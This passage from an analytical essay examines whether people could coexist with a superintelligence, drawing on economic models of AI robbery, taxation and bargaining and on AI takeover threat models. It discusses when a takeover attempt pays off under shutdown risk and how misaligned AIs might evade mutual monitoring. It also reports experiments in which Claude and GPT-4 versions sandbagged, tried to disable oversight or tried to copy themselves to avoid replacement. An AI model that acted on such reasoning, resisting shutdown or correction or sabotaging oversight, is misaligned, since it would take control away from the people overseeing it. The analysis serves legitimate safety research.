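Salib and Goldstein make an exception for AIs so powerful that they need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Such an AI would have no reason to keep the peace for the sake of trade, so the proposal depends on how long people would have something to sell. In the example above, if trade lasted only five years, peace would be worth only 4,500, and a surprise attack would again be worth more than peace.

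### Could trade make matters worse?

Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of repeated dealings does not deter them, because the victim of the first betrayal cannot retaliate. Trade may still help, but only if the future gains exceed everything the attacker could seize, which for an AI might include most of the world's resources.

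An AI could also spend its earnings on computers and become stronger faster. In the two-period example, this would reduce humans' later chance of winning and give them more reason to fight now. Salib and Goldstein reply that where the rights would make any difference, we should expect them to reduce conflict. That is plausible as long as trade remains valuable to the AI.

Trade is less likely to keep the peace if everyone expects its benefits to end. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI would not rely on protective rights if it expected people to withdraw them one day, because it would have reason to attack first. People could likewise see reason to attack first if they expected an AI to eventually stop needing to trade. Uncertainty about the date would help, since neither side would know when to strike, but the problem would remain.

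The AI would also have to trust human laws. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal rules are hard to abandon suddenly, because millions of officials, judges and citizens organise their behaviour around them. But US officials stretched existing rules to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, which suggests this protection has limits.

### The dispute over treating AI well

Anthropic took a small step towards protecting AI in October 2026. It announced a ban, effective from 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (2026). The ban covers only extreme cases, so users can still get frustrated, write dark fiction or do research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their treatment matters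 for their own sake.

The rule resembles the right not to be harmed, which Salib and Goldstein expect to do little for human safety. It is weaker than a legal right, because Anthropic can change it and Claude cannot enforce it. Anthropic gives up very little by following it, so the company will probably keep it, but for the same reason it would give an AI with conflicting goals little incentive to choose peace.

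Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. If he is right, cruelty to them harms nobody. That would not affect Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which depends only on whether an AI responds to incentives. An AI could do so without feeling anything, just as a chess program protects its queen.

His other objection applies more directly. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026) reports that he called protecting the welfare of models "very dangerous". He thinks models will become very hard to control if developers tell them during training that their welfare matters. A law giving AIs rights could have a similar effect, since later models would probably learn about it from their training data.

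One reply is that AIs can resist control without such encouragement. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some made deliberate mistakes, tried to disable their oversight or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. This shows that avoiding talk of welfare is not enough to make a model safe, but such talk could still make a model less safe. Researchers could test Suleyman's claim by training two otherwise identical models, teaching only one that its welfare matters, and comparing how they respond to a shutdown.

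Pope Leo XIV objects for a different reason. On 30 October 2026 he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (Catholic World News, 2026). For example, a company might put a dangerous business in the name of an AI with few assets and tell victims to sue the AI. Lawmakers could prevent this by keeping the company liable as well. Salib and Goldstein would add that laws aimed only at humans will fail once AIs act without human supervision. These replies address the pope's worry about money and liability better than his insistence that humans oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. Property rights would not require anyone to hand over those decisions, but a rich AI might gain influence over the people who make them.

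In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) propose going further than property rights. They agree with the philosopher Totschnig that trying to keep an advanced AI under control might cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. They suggest that developers loosen control gradually, as parents do with a growing child, and eventually negotiate with the AI as an independent party.

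To show how cooperation could work, they draw on game theory in which players do not simply pursue their own interests. In a Berge equilibrium, for example, each player's choice is the best one for the other. If humans and the AI chose this way in Salib and Goldstein's game, they would leave each other alone and each receive a payoff of 3,000. But an AI that chose what was best for people would already be largely aligned. If developers loosened control over an AI that was not aligned, they might only hasten the shift in power.

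Saklakov's formula still gives some support to Mossakowski and Grass's warning about control. With a takeover cost of 10, the AI's gain from a successful takeover is about 39 when the risk of shutdown is 1% per step, and about 80 when it is 10%. At the higher risk, the AI needs only about a one in five chance of success to gain from an attempt, compared with three in five at the lower risk. Threatening an AI with shutdown is therefore most dangerous when people are likely to attempt the shutdown but cannot be confident that it will work.

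## Would a superintelligence need people?

Trade can keep the peace between people and an AI only while people have something to sell. With good enough robots, a superintelligence might be better than people at physical work as well as at thinking. Economists argue that people would still have something to offer, because someone who is better at everything can still gain from trading with someone who is worse.

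### Comparative advantage

A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary will still hire one, because typing would take time away from his deals. The secretary has a comparative advantage in typing, meaning he gives up less than his employer would by spending time on it.

The economics writer Noah Smith applied this idea to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), which he republished with clarifications on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. In his example, a human doctor keeps her job although an AI is five times better at it. An hour of her work is worth $200. A certain amount of computing power can do either an hour of a doctor's work, worth $1,000, or some electrical engineering worth $2,000. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, together they produce $2,200. If the AI sees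 the patient, they produce $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can earn at something she is worse at.

Many readers objected that computing power would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replies that more AI would make society richer, and richer people would find more valuable uses for AI, so it would still be wasteful to use AI for the least valuable tasks. His argument needs only a limit on AI that doesn't also apply to people. Computing power could be that limit, because human brains and muscles don't run on chips.

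*Why I'm worried about job loss*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that comparative advantage implies some human labour will keep some value, but doesn't determine how much that labour will pay, how many jobs there will be or who will get most of the gains. Smith himself cites a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages fall suddenly when machines take over the last task that only people could do. Until then, human work makes the machines more productive. Afterwards it is just a poor substitute for them, though it still earns something.

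Smith also admits an exception that could be fatal. People don't need chips, but both they and AI need energy. Suppose the energy that supports the doctor for an hour of work could instead run AI that produces $500. She earns at most $200 for that hour, so a data centre can outbid her for the energy. If energy is all it takes to make more computing power, Smith writes, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings". Markets have done similar things before. Smith mentions that growing cash crops in India may have worsened a famine that killed millions in the late 1800s.

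He has two reasons to think this won't happen. First, chips need much more than energy. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something else must be limiting computing power. Second, most governments would probably tax AI or ration its energy before letting their citizens starve.

Neither reason is very reassuring about a superintelligence. Chips are hard to make partly because of problems that human engineers haven't solved, and a superintelligence might solve them. Governments can ration an AI's energy only while they control the AI. In the 2026 version of his essay, Smith describes it as a case for laws to stop AI from taking too much land and energy. He says he assumed people would own the AI, so his argument works best if people are still in charge.

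### An AI that can rob people

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) considers an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and would rather steal than pay. In his example, the AI needs zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. He works through four situations, starting with one in which people can still fight back.

In that situation, the AI chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and people then choose whether to punish a theft. The AI does best if it steals and people don't punish it, and worst if they do. People will punish a theft only if they would lose less by punishing it than by accepting it. Suppose they would lose 50 by accepting the theft, but only 30 by taking back the zinc and cutting off the AI's electricity. The AI can see that they would punish it, so it buys the zinc. If they would lose 70 by punishing it, they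 would accept the theft, so the AI steals.

Thompson then makes the AI too strong to punish, but gives it equally strong rivals in neighbouring territories. People can't stop the local AI from stealing, but they can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. The AI can therefore take everything and lose future income when people leave, or take little enough that they stay. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which AIs compete for people by robbing them less.

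This protection works only if the rivals don't collude and people are free to leave. An AI strong enough to take whatever it likes may also be able to close its borders, as East Germany did in 1961.

### Why a lone ruler might tax instead of rob

If people cannot leave, they have a single ruler with nothing to fear from them. Drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, Thompson argues that even this ruler has a reason for restraint. A ruler that expects to stay in power benefits from what its subjects will produce later. If it takes everything this year, they will have little reason to produce much next year.

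Let *S* be what the AI gains by taking everything once, *T* the tax it could collect every year instead, and *s* the smaller amount it could collect each year after a robbery. The AI's patience, δ, is the value it puts on a gain next year as a fraction of the same gain this year. Taxing people for ever is then worth

*T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* + … = *T*/(1 − δ).

Robbing them now and collecting the smaller amount afterwards is worth

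*S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ).

The AI does at least as well by taxing if *T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives *T* ≥ *S* − δ(*S* − *s*), so the AI taxes if

δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

Suppose a superintelligence can either tax people 30 a year or take everything they have, which yields 100 at once and 5 a year afterwards. Taxing is at least as good for the AI only if its patience, meaning the value it puts on next year's income relative to this year's, is at least 70/95, or about 0.74.

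| AI's patience | Value of taxing | Value of robbing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 105 |
| 0.74 | 115 | 114 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 145 |

The same formula applies when people can flee to a rival. *T* is then what the AI takes each year, and *s* is what it can still collect after some people have left.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns that researchers who try to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals could make a powerful AI more likely to rob people.

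But an AI's patience also depends on how secure its power is. If it has a 30% chance each year of losing power to a rival or a newer model, it can't value next year's tax at more than 70% of this year's, and with these numbers it will rob people. AIs competing for dominance during an intelligence explosion could therefore be more dangerous than one that had already won.

A secure ruler might even limit its own power, because if it could credibly promise a fixed tax rate, people would produce more and it would have more to tax. But Thompson accepts that the ruler could also be a slave owner, which would provide food, education and medical care only as far as they raised people's output. People would reach the survival grade of coexistence, but the model doesn't guarantee that they would be as well off as they were before AI.

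### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last situation, the AI has only one chance to take anything from people, perhaps because many AIs have insecure claims to the same territory. In that case, no AI has a reason to leave anything for later. Thompson adapts fellow economist Peter Leeson's model of bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

People know the AI will seize any surplus, so they produce only enough to live on. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, but it can take what little people have, ignore them, or pay now for zinc they will mine later. If the zinc is worth 60 to the AI, and it could earn 45 by ignoring people and doing something else, it will pay in advance as long as its patience is at least 45/60, or 0.75. People will deliver the zinc, because otherwise the AI will take what they have as repayment.

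The game leaves out forced labour, although an AI strong enough to rob people could probably make them work too. It also treats people as a single seller. If some people produced a surplus while others held back, the AI could take that surplus.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. This usefully corrects the idea that a powerful AI with alien goals would inevitably destroy humanity. But the conclusion depends on the AI having no better option than trading with people or taxing them. If the AI in the last example could earn 70 elsewhere instead of 45, it would never pay for zinc worth 60, however patient it was.

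### How much could people ask for?

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) presents a model in which the value of people's help can fall to zero. Mohseni asks when people could remain at least as well off as they were before AI, the no-loss grade of coexistence. His model also covers an AI that cares about people to some degree, but the results on exchange assume that it doesn't care about them at all.

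People and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its output that it could produce without people's help. If people stopped working for it, an AI with θ = 0.6 would lose 40% of its output, and one with θ = 1 would lose nothing.

Mohseni compares any deal with two benchmarks. The baseline is what people had before AI, when all the resources were theirs. The disagreement point is what they would have if bargaining failed, and it can be lower than the baseline. A farmer who refuses to deal with a new neighbour normally keeps what he had, but if the neighbour can divert his river, refusing may leave him poorer than before they met. An AI could similarly leave people worse off by outbidding them for land and energy, or by taking those resources by force.

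What the AI can do alone limits how much people can get through exchange. Suppose the AI would produce 100 with all the resources and people's full help, and 100θ with all the resources but no help. If it gives people a share *x* of the resources in return for their help, it produces 100(1 − *x*). It gains only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ, so it will never give people a share larger than 1 − θ.

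If AI makes resources ten times as productive for people, they can live as well as before on a tenth of the resources. In Mohseni's formula, people's payoff is 1 − *e*<sup>−*sx*</sup>, where *x* is the amount of resources they hold and *s* is how productive those resources are. Before AI, *s* and *x* were both 1. If *s* rises to 10, people get the same payoff from an *x* of 0.1. Exchange can then protect them only if 0.1 is less than 1 − θ, where θ is the AI's independence, so θ must be below 0.9.

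| Productivity of people's resources | Share they need | AI's independence must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as high | 50% | 0.5 |
| 10 times as high | 10% | 0.9 |
| 100 times as high | 1% | 0.99 |

People can help the AI only if they have enough resources to sustain their work and institutions. If that takes 5% of all resources, the limit on independence can't rise above 0.95, however productive the resources become.

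The AI's capability doesn't directly affect the most that people can get through exchange. An AI that becomes a thousand times as productive with people's help also becomes a thousand times as productive without it, so it would still lose the same fraction of its output without them. Greater capability lowers that limit only if it also makes the AI more independent of people. But it could weaken their position in other ways, by giving the AI more bargaining power or by leaving people with less if bargaining fails. If the AI is fully independent, people can't get anything through exchange however productive it becomes, because anything it leaves to them reduces its own output and brings it nothing in return.

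Comparative advantage therefore doesn't guarantee that people lose nothing, because it requires only that they add something to the AI's output. To stay as well off as before, they must add more than the AI would have produced with their share of the resources. If the AI's independence is 0.97 and people need 10% of the resources, they add 3% to its output but use resources that would have produced 10%. Smith's data centre outbids the doctor for the same reason.

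### Bargaining power and competing suppliers

An AI that could pay people enough might still pay them less. To predict the split, Mohseni uses a standard solution from bargaining theory, due to John Nash. The two sides agree on the split that maximises

(people's gain)<sup>1−*p*</sup> × (AI's gain)<sup>*p*</sup>,

where each side measures its gain from its disagreement point. The number *p* is the AI's bargaining power, which reflects advantages such as patience, speed and an ability to make commitments.

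Suppose the AI's independence is 0.5, resources are ten times as productive for people as before, and people need 5% of the resources to keep working. Suppose also that people would lose half of their pre-AI payoff if bargaining failed. The AI would then gain from any deal that gave people between 5% and 50% of the resources, and people would need 10% to be as well off as before. Mohseni's formulas give these results.

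| AI's bargaining power | People's share | People's payoff compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 132% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 85% |
| Close to 1 | 5% | 62% |

People end up worse off than before AI once the AI's bargaining power exceeds about 0.82, even though the AI depends on them for half its output. As its bargaining power approaches 1, the AI gives them only enough to keep them working, or what they would get without an agreement if that is more.

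Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions. In 62% of them, a deal could leave both sides better off than they would be without each other, but an AI that cared nothing for people agreed to one in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities, but they show how much bargaining power can matter.

Competition between AIs would help people up to a point. If several AIs wanted the same people's help, they would raise their offers until people's share reached 1 − θ, at which point the winning AI would gain nothing from the deal. If θ, the AIs' independence, were 0.95, the highest offer would be 5% of the resources, which is less than the 10% that people need in the example. AIs that were copies of one model might not compete with one another at all.

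People would get less from an AI if they competed to supply it. Suppose either of two cities could run all of an AI's chip factories. Each had 100 before AI and would have 50 without a deal. If one city asks for 90, the other can win the contract by asking for 80, and they will keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 50. Mohseni proves that this happens however much the AI depends on the factories. A group can hold out for more only if the AI can't get the same thing from anyone else, for instance because all the suppliers bargain together. The proof assumes that any one group can supply everything the AI needs. If the AI needed both cities, neither could undercut the other.

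People who control something scarce could therefore do well while everyone else became poorer. In one of Mohseni's examples, a twentieth of the population controls the computing that the AI depends on. This elite stays above its baseline until the AI's independence passes about 0.92, but everyone else is already below theirs at 0.5. The difference comes from his assumptions that everyone else has less bargaining power and would lose more if bargaining failed. With the elite's advantages, everyone else would also stay above their baseline at 0.5.

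### Where the two arguments part

Thompson and Mohseni are partly answering different questions. Thompson asks whether an AI would take everything, while Mohseni asks whether people would be worse off than before. People who paid a crushing tax forever would avoid the disaster Thompson has in mind, but they would probably be worse off than before.

They also disagree about whether human output would still be valuable to a superintelligence. Thompson relies on comparative advantage, arguing in a footnote that a superintelligence would have better uses for its computing power than mundane work such as producing zinc, so it would leave that work to people and tax them. The argument assumes that the AI couldn't make better use of the land and energy people need.

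Thompson's formula shows how much the AI's choice depends on whether it needs people. Suppose that after robbing people, the AI could clear them off the land and run the mines with robots, earning *R* a year. *R* then replaces *s*, and the AI keeps people and taxes them only if its patience is at least (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *R*), where *S* is still 100 and *T* is still 30.

| Yearly earnings without people | Patience needed for the AI to keep taxing |
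|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 29 | 0.99 |
| 30 or more | No amount is enough |

Once robots earn more than the tax, patience no longer protects people and instead makes replacing them more attractive to the AI. If the AI could earn 40 a year without people and its patience were 0.9, taxing them would be worth 300 and replacing them 460.

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI. He writes that it would have little reason to steal but might harm people as a side effect of its work, as a polluting factory does. He suggests that people could pay it to do less damage, but they may have nothing to offer, because by assumption the AI doesn't need anything they have.

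The main question is how independent a superintelligence would become. Mohseni explicitly assumes that independence rises with capability. He expects AI's dependence on people to end once AI can do all human work and robots can run the whole supply chain for computing. He also notes that new tasks for people may keep appearing, as they have in the past, in which case the dependence might never end.

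A superintelligence would, by definition, need little human help with thinking and planning, but replacing people in physical work might take longer. Until robots could run mines, power stations and chip factories, it would need people to run them, and destroying humanity would be self-defeating. However, it would need only particular workers, far fewer than eight billion people, and it would have a strong reason to build robots to replace them.

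### Partners that stopped being needed

A mutualism is a relationship between species that benefits both. Some mutualisms between very unequal partners have lasted a very long time. The best-known example is the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that supplies most of its energy. Mitochondria descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago.

The bacteria that became mitochondria survived, but their descendants can no longer live on their own. Karnkowska and Hampl (2016), in *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*, explain that between 1,000 and 3,000 of the original bacterium's genes disappeared or moved to the host cell's nucleus. The host now makes most of the proteins that a mitochondrion needs.

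In 2016, Karnkowska, Hampl and their colleagues reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled creature that lives in the guts of animals, has no mitochondria or any remnant of them. Biologists had thought that every organism with complex cells, including all animals, plants and fungi, had one or the other. Many organisms that live where there is little oxygen, as in a gut, have stopped using mitochondria to burn food. They usually keep a shrunken version because it assembles small clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins need to work. But the ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* had picked up bacterial genes that do this job elsewhere in the cell.

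This substitute alone was not enough for the mitochondrion to be lost. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* (Novák, Treitli and colleagues, 2023) compares *Monocercomonoides* with four relatives. Two of them live freely in water and have the same substitute, but they keep a reduced mitochondrion, apparently because it supplies an ingredient for making an amino acid. *Monocercomonoides* and the other two relatives live inside animals and have lost both that chemical process and the mitochondrion. The paper dates the loss to about 100 million years ago.

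The case fits Mohseni's model because the partner vanished only after the cell needed nothing from it. It also shows that complete independence can be hard to reach, since no other group of complex cells is known to have lost its mitochondria. But evolution can't plan ahead, and the cell has to keep working at every step. A superintelligence could list every task that still needed people and design a way to do each one without them.

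Looser partnerships seem to break up more often. Most land plants give carbon to fungi in their roots and get minerals such as phosphorus in return. Several groups of plants have independently lost the ability to form this partnership, according to *Convergent losses of arbuscular mycorrhizal symbiosis in carnivorous plants*. They have usually switched to other partners or ways of getting nutrients, such as living as parasites.

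Domesticated animals are closer to the subjects of Thompson's patient ruler. A dairy farmer feeds her cows, protects them from predators and pays for a vet, because healthy cows give more milk. She also decides when they breed and when they die. Domestication has greatly increased the number of cows, but hardly anyone would want humans to be treated the same way.

### Horses after the tractor

Americans had good reason to look after their horses until they found something better to do the work. The number of horses and mules in the United States then fell by 88%, from 26.5 million in 1915 to 3.1 million in 1960 (Kilby, 2007, *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*).

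Farmers were almost exactly like the rulers Thompson describes. They took everything their horses produced and expected to do so for years, so they fed and sheltered the animals. This protected the horses only until tractors could do the work more cheaply. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a US Department of Agriculture report, cites a 1943 study in the South which found that replacing mules with a tractor cut the operating costs of some tasks by up to half.

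Horses also used land that had other uses. Between 1880 and 1920, farm draft animals ate the output of about 22% of harvested US cropland, according to *Reshaping the Landscape*. A farmer who switched to a tractor could use that land to grow crops for sale. Smith puts less weight on feed, which became cheaper over time, than on the city land that stables occupied and the human effort that horses required. On either account, horses were no longer worth the scarce resources they used once machines could do their work.

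The horses' comparative advantage never quite disappeared. Csorba reports that about a third of American farms still used horses or mules for at least one day's work in 1956. Many were small farms, where a tractor would have cost more than it saved. But two thirds of the farms using the animals did so for fewer than ten days that year. About half of the horses and mules that left farms in 1956 went to slaughterhouses to be made into animal food, mostly for cats and dogs.

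People have advantages that horses lacked when tractors replaced them. They own the land, make the laws and can see a replacement coming, so they could ration the energy that AI uses or refuse to build machines that make them unnecessary. The comparison with horses is therefore a poor guide to what will happen while people keep these advantages. It is a better guide to what might happen if they lost them and had only their work to offer.

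The number of horses later recovered because people liked having them, not because farmers needed them again. Kilby reports an industry survey that counted 9.2 million in 2003, by which time most American horses were companions or used for recreation. Wild horses are legally protected, but officials decide how many there should be. On the Maryland side of Assateague Island, the National Park Service uses contraceptive injections to keep the herd at 150 adults.

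## What could protect people whom it does not need?

The wild horses on Assateague Island have somewhere to graze only because people let them. In *Of Justice* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures in a similar position. They live among humans but are so much weaker in body and mind that they can't resist anything humans do to them or make anyone regret it. Hume thought that common humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They would have no property rights, because "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

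If a superintelligence neither needed nor feared people, they would be in the same position as the creatures. This is the hard case for coexistence, because trade, taxation and the threat of retaliation protect only those who have something to offer or some way to fight back.

Hume used "justice" mainly to mean the rules of property and promises, which he thought existed because they were useful to society. Two farmers of similar strength both gain by leaving each other's fields alone. If one were too weak ever to harm the other, the stronger farmer would gain nothing from the rule, and Hume thought it would not bind him.

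Hume believed that this was already the situation of animals. He also wrote that Europeans' superiority had tempted them to see the peoples they colonised in the same way, and that they had thrown off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". This example weakens his reassurance, since these Europeans did not show the gentleness he thought the strong still owed the weak. He thought that women had done better, because although men acting together were strong enough to keep them in subjection, women could usually charm their way to a share in society's rights. People might find it harder to charm or divide a superintelligence that consisted of many copies of one model.

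For now, AI is the weaker party, and Degroot (2026) argues in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways* that people should attend to AI's needs as well as ask it to serve theirs.

### What contract theories offer

Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls Hume's paragraph controversial and connects it with the idea that justice requires a rough equality of power. *Hume on Resentment* points out that the creatures in it are rational enough to obey orders, surrender what they have and resent their position. They are ruled by a society whose conventions do nothing for them.

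The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on a similar basis in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He derived moral rules from the bargain that self-interested people would strike because each does better by cooperating. The bargain is imaginary, so, as Eggers stresses in *A challenge to contractarianism*, the theory does not exclude small children or comatose patients merely because they can't consent. But self-interested bargainers have no reason to include anyone from whom they gain nothing. Gauthier also limits how far people may exploit one another before they start to bargain, but this protects only possible partners. A superintelligence that wanted nothing from people would have no reason to observe that limit.

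The American philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing society's rules without knowing who they will be. *Contractualism and Animals* explains that these people understand psychology and economics in general but don't know how intelligent they themselves are. Someone who might turn out to be an ordinary human or a superintelligence would probably insist on rules that protected humans.

Rawls's approach gives people a better moral claim than Gauthier's, but the claim has limits. *Contractualism on animals* argues that such a contract gives moral standing to all rational agents and to nothing else. A superintelligence might set its standard of rationality so high that people fell below it. More seriously, a proof that an AI ought to respect people would not make it want to. Rawls's imaginary choice appeals to someone who already cares about being fair. His theory is therefore more useful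 as a description of values that developers might try to give an AI than as protection against an AI that lacks them.

### A mother and her baby

Hume thought that nobody would need rules of justice if everyone cared about others as much as about themselves, and that families came closest to this. Geoffrey Hinton hopes that AI will care about people in a similar way. According to Mohseni, Hinton argues that an AI will replace people unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. The comparison suits an AI that doesn't need people, because a baby can't pay its mother, punish her or hold her to a contract, yet most mothers look after their babies anyway.

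Most mothers care for their children because evolution favoured parents who looked after their young. An AI has no such ancestry, so developers would have to train it to care about people, without a reliable way to check that they had succeeded. Competition between AIs might also weaken that care, because an AI that gives resources to people has less for itself.

Training might also make an AI care about the wrong thing. An AI that learned from people's ratings might care about how satisfied they say they are, which only partly depends on how well their lives are going. Mohseni calculates how much such a substitute weakens alignment. Suppose an AI gives a weight of 0.9 to its measure of human welfare and 0.1 to its own goal, but only a tenth of that measure responds to how people actually fare. It will then bargain like an AI that gives real human welfare a weight of 0.47.

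Even if a superintelligence loved people as a mother loves her baby, that would not guarantee them a say in its decisions. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but it doesn't choose where the family lives.

### How much care would be enough?

Mohseni uses his bargaining model to ask how aligned a fully independent AI must be for people to stay at least as well off as they were before AI. He measures alignment, α, as the weight the AI gives to people's payoff, with the remaining 1 − α going to its own goal.

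Let κ be how much the AI can produce towards its own goal with each unit of resources, *x* the share of resources that people need, and *b* the payoff they had before AI. Leaving people their share costs the AI κ*x* of its own output and gives people *b*. The AI prefers this to having no people at all only if α*b* is greater than (1 − α)κ*x*, which means that

α > κ*x*/(κ*x* + *b*).

The figures below are for a case where people need a tenth of the resources and had a payoff of 0.632 before AI. The last column shows how aligned the AI must be if it also has all the bargaining power.

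| AI's output per unit of resources | Minimum alignment | With all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

The last column is higher because each extra unit of resources helps people less than the one before. An AI that can dictate terms will stop giving once the next unit is worth more to it than the benefit to people, even if what it has given so far has been worthwhile.

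These numbers depend on arbitrary units. If we measured the AI's output in units ten times as large, 1,000 would become 100 and the minimum would drop from 0.994 to 0.94, although nothing about the AI had changed. Nobody can measure a real model's alignment on this scale, so a developer can't use the table to determine whether a particular AI is safe.

The rise towards 1 occurs whatever units we choose, but it assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes worth more and more to it, without limit, compared with what that unit is worth to people. An AI that wanted only to prove ten theorems would not fit this description. Across Mohseni's 16,384 combinations of assumptions, people needed an alignment of at least 0.9 in 42% of cases if the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and in none if it didn't.

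Economic growth could also help. If the AI's output per unit rose from 10 to 1,000 while the share people needed fell from a tenth to a thousandth, the minimum would stay at 0.61. But people will always need some food, land and energy, so their share can't keep shrinking as fast as an AI's abilities might grow.

### Would an indifferent AI leave people alone?

Hume also argued that justice would be unnecessary if resources were abundant. People don't divide up the air, for example, because there is enough for everyone. An AI with abundant resources might likewise have no reason to take what people have.

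The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made a related argument in 2024. As Mohseni summarises it, an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them, and satisfying people who only want to consume takes few resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* had taken the opposite position a few months earlier.

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. An AI that surrounded the sun with solar panels could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost no power, but it would still need a reason to do so. Someone with $2.2 billion could give any stranger a dollar without noticing, yet most strangers get nothing. In Mohseni's model, a fully independent AI with insatiable goals and no care for people leaves them nothing. If its goals have a limit, it may already have met them.

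An AI that cared about people even very slightly might leave them the sunlight they need. If its output is 1,000 per unit and people need only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, the minimum alignment in Mohseni's formula is less than one in a million. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore requires an AI that hardly cares about people at all, or one whose output per unit becomes enormously larger.

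Timing is a bigger problem for Barnett's argument. People need only a small share of the solar system's resources, but an AI would start on Earth, where they use a large part of the good land and energy. If they needed a tenth of what the AI could reach, the minimum would be 0.994 again. They would have to survive that stage before their share became small.

People have destroyed many species without wishing them harm. Bengio and colleagues use this as a warning and compare AI to an invasive species. An invasive species may compete with native ones for the same living space and lose nothing when they disappear, whereas a predator depends on its prey and would suffer if it killed them all. Competition is a more natural comparison for AI than hunting because developers design AI to do the work people do.

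An indifferent AI might also attack people to avoid being switched off, and Bengio and colleagues expect any deal with it to last only until it could win. If people gave up the means to shut it down, it would have less reason to attack, but they would be unable to deter it.

Mohseni accepts that Barnett's argument works for people who care only about consumption. An AI would give up more to accommodate people who also want to correct it, because a correction could stop it from achieving its goal. Suppose people value control and consumption equally, and the AI would otherwise achieve its goal completely. If people with full control would correct it 10% of the time, it must have an alignment of at least 0.17 to accept their control. If they would always correct it, the minimum is 0.67. This holds even if the AI's goals have a limit. An AI might therefore leave people in comfort for the reason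 Barnett gives and still refuse to let them change what it does.

### Could AIs police one another?

The discussion so far assumes a single superintelligence with fixed goals. In practice there could be many AIs, and some might care about people while others didn't. An AI that leaves a tenth of its resources to people keeps only nine tenths to invest in more computers and copies of itself. Unless uncaring AIs faced some penalty, they would grow faster and eventually hold almost everything.

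Mohseni proves that misaligned AIs spread unless their expected penalty is at least as large as the share of resources that aligned AIs leave to people. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the fraction of its resources that a misaligned AI loses when detected. If aligned AIs leave people 10%, a 50% chance of losing 30% is enough to stop misaligned AIs from spreading, because the average loss is 15%, but a 50% chance of losing 10% is not.

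If the AIs police themselves, the penalty becomes less reliable as more of them turn misaligned, because fewer honest monitors remain. Suppose aligned AIs give up 10%, and a misaligned one would lose 50% on average if all the others were honest. Once 80% are misaligned, only a fifth of the monitors remain, and the expected penalty has fallen to 10%, the same as what aligned AIs give up. Misaligned AIs die out if their share is below this tipping point and take over if it is above.

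| Average loss when all monitors are honest | Tipping point |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% misaligned |
| 20% | 50% misaligned |
| 12% | 17% misaligned |
| 10% or less | None, because they spread from the start |

More capable AIs may be better at hiding, which would lower the penalty and bring the tipping point closer. In one of Mohseni's simulations, 80% of the AIs begin with an alignment of at least 0.99, and the AIs gradually go from depending on people to being fully independent of them. People fall below their old standard of living about three quarters of the way through this transition if the mix of AIs stays the same, but less than a third of the way through if misaligned AIs can spread quickly.

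One generous AI might not be enough to protect people. AIs that all care somewhat about people would each prefer that another AI provide for people. Mohseni shows that if AIs grow by keeping resources and nobody penalises selfishness, a single AI that cares too little can eventually reduce people's share to the bare minimum they need or less. That AI keeps all its resources, so it outgrows the ones that give some away.

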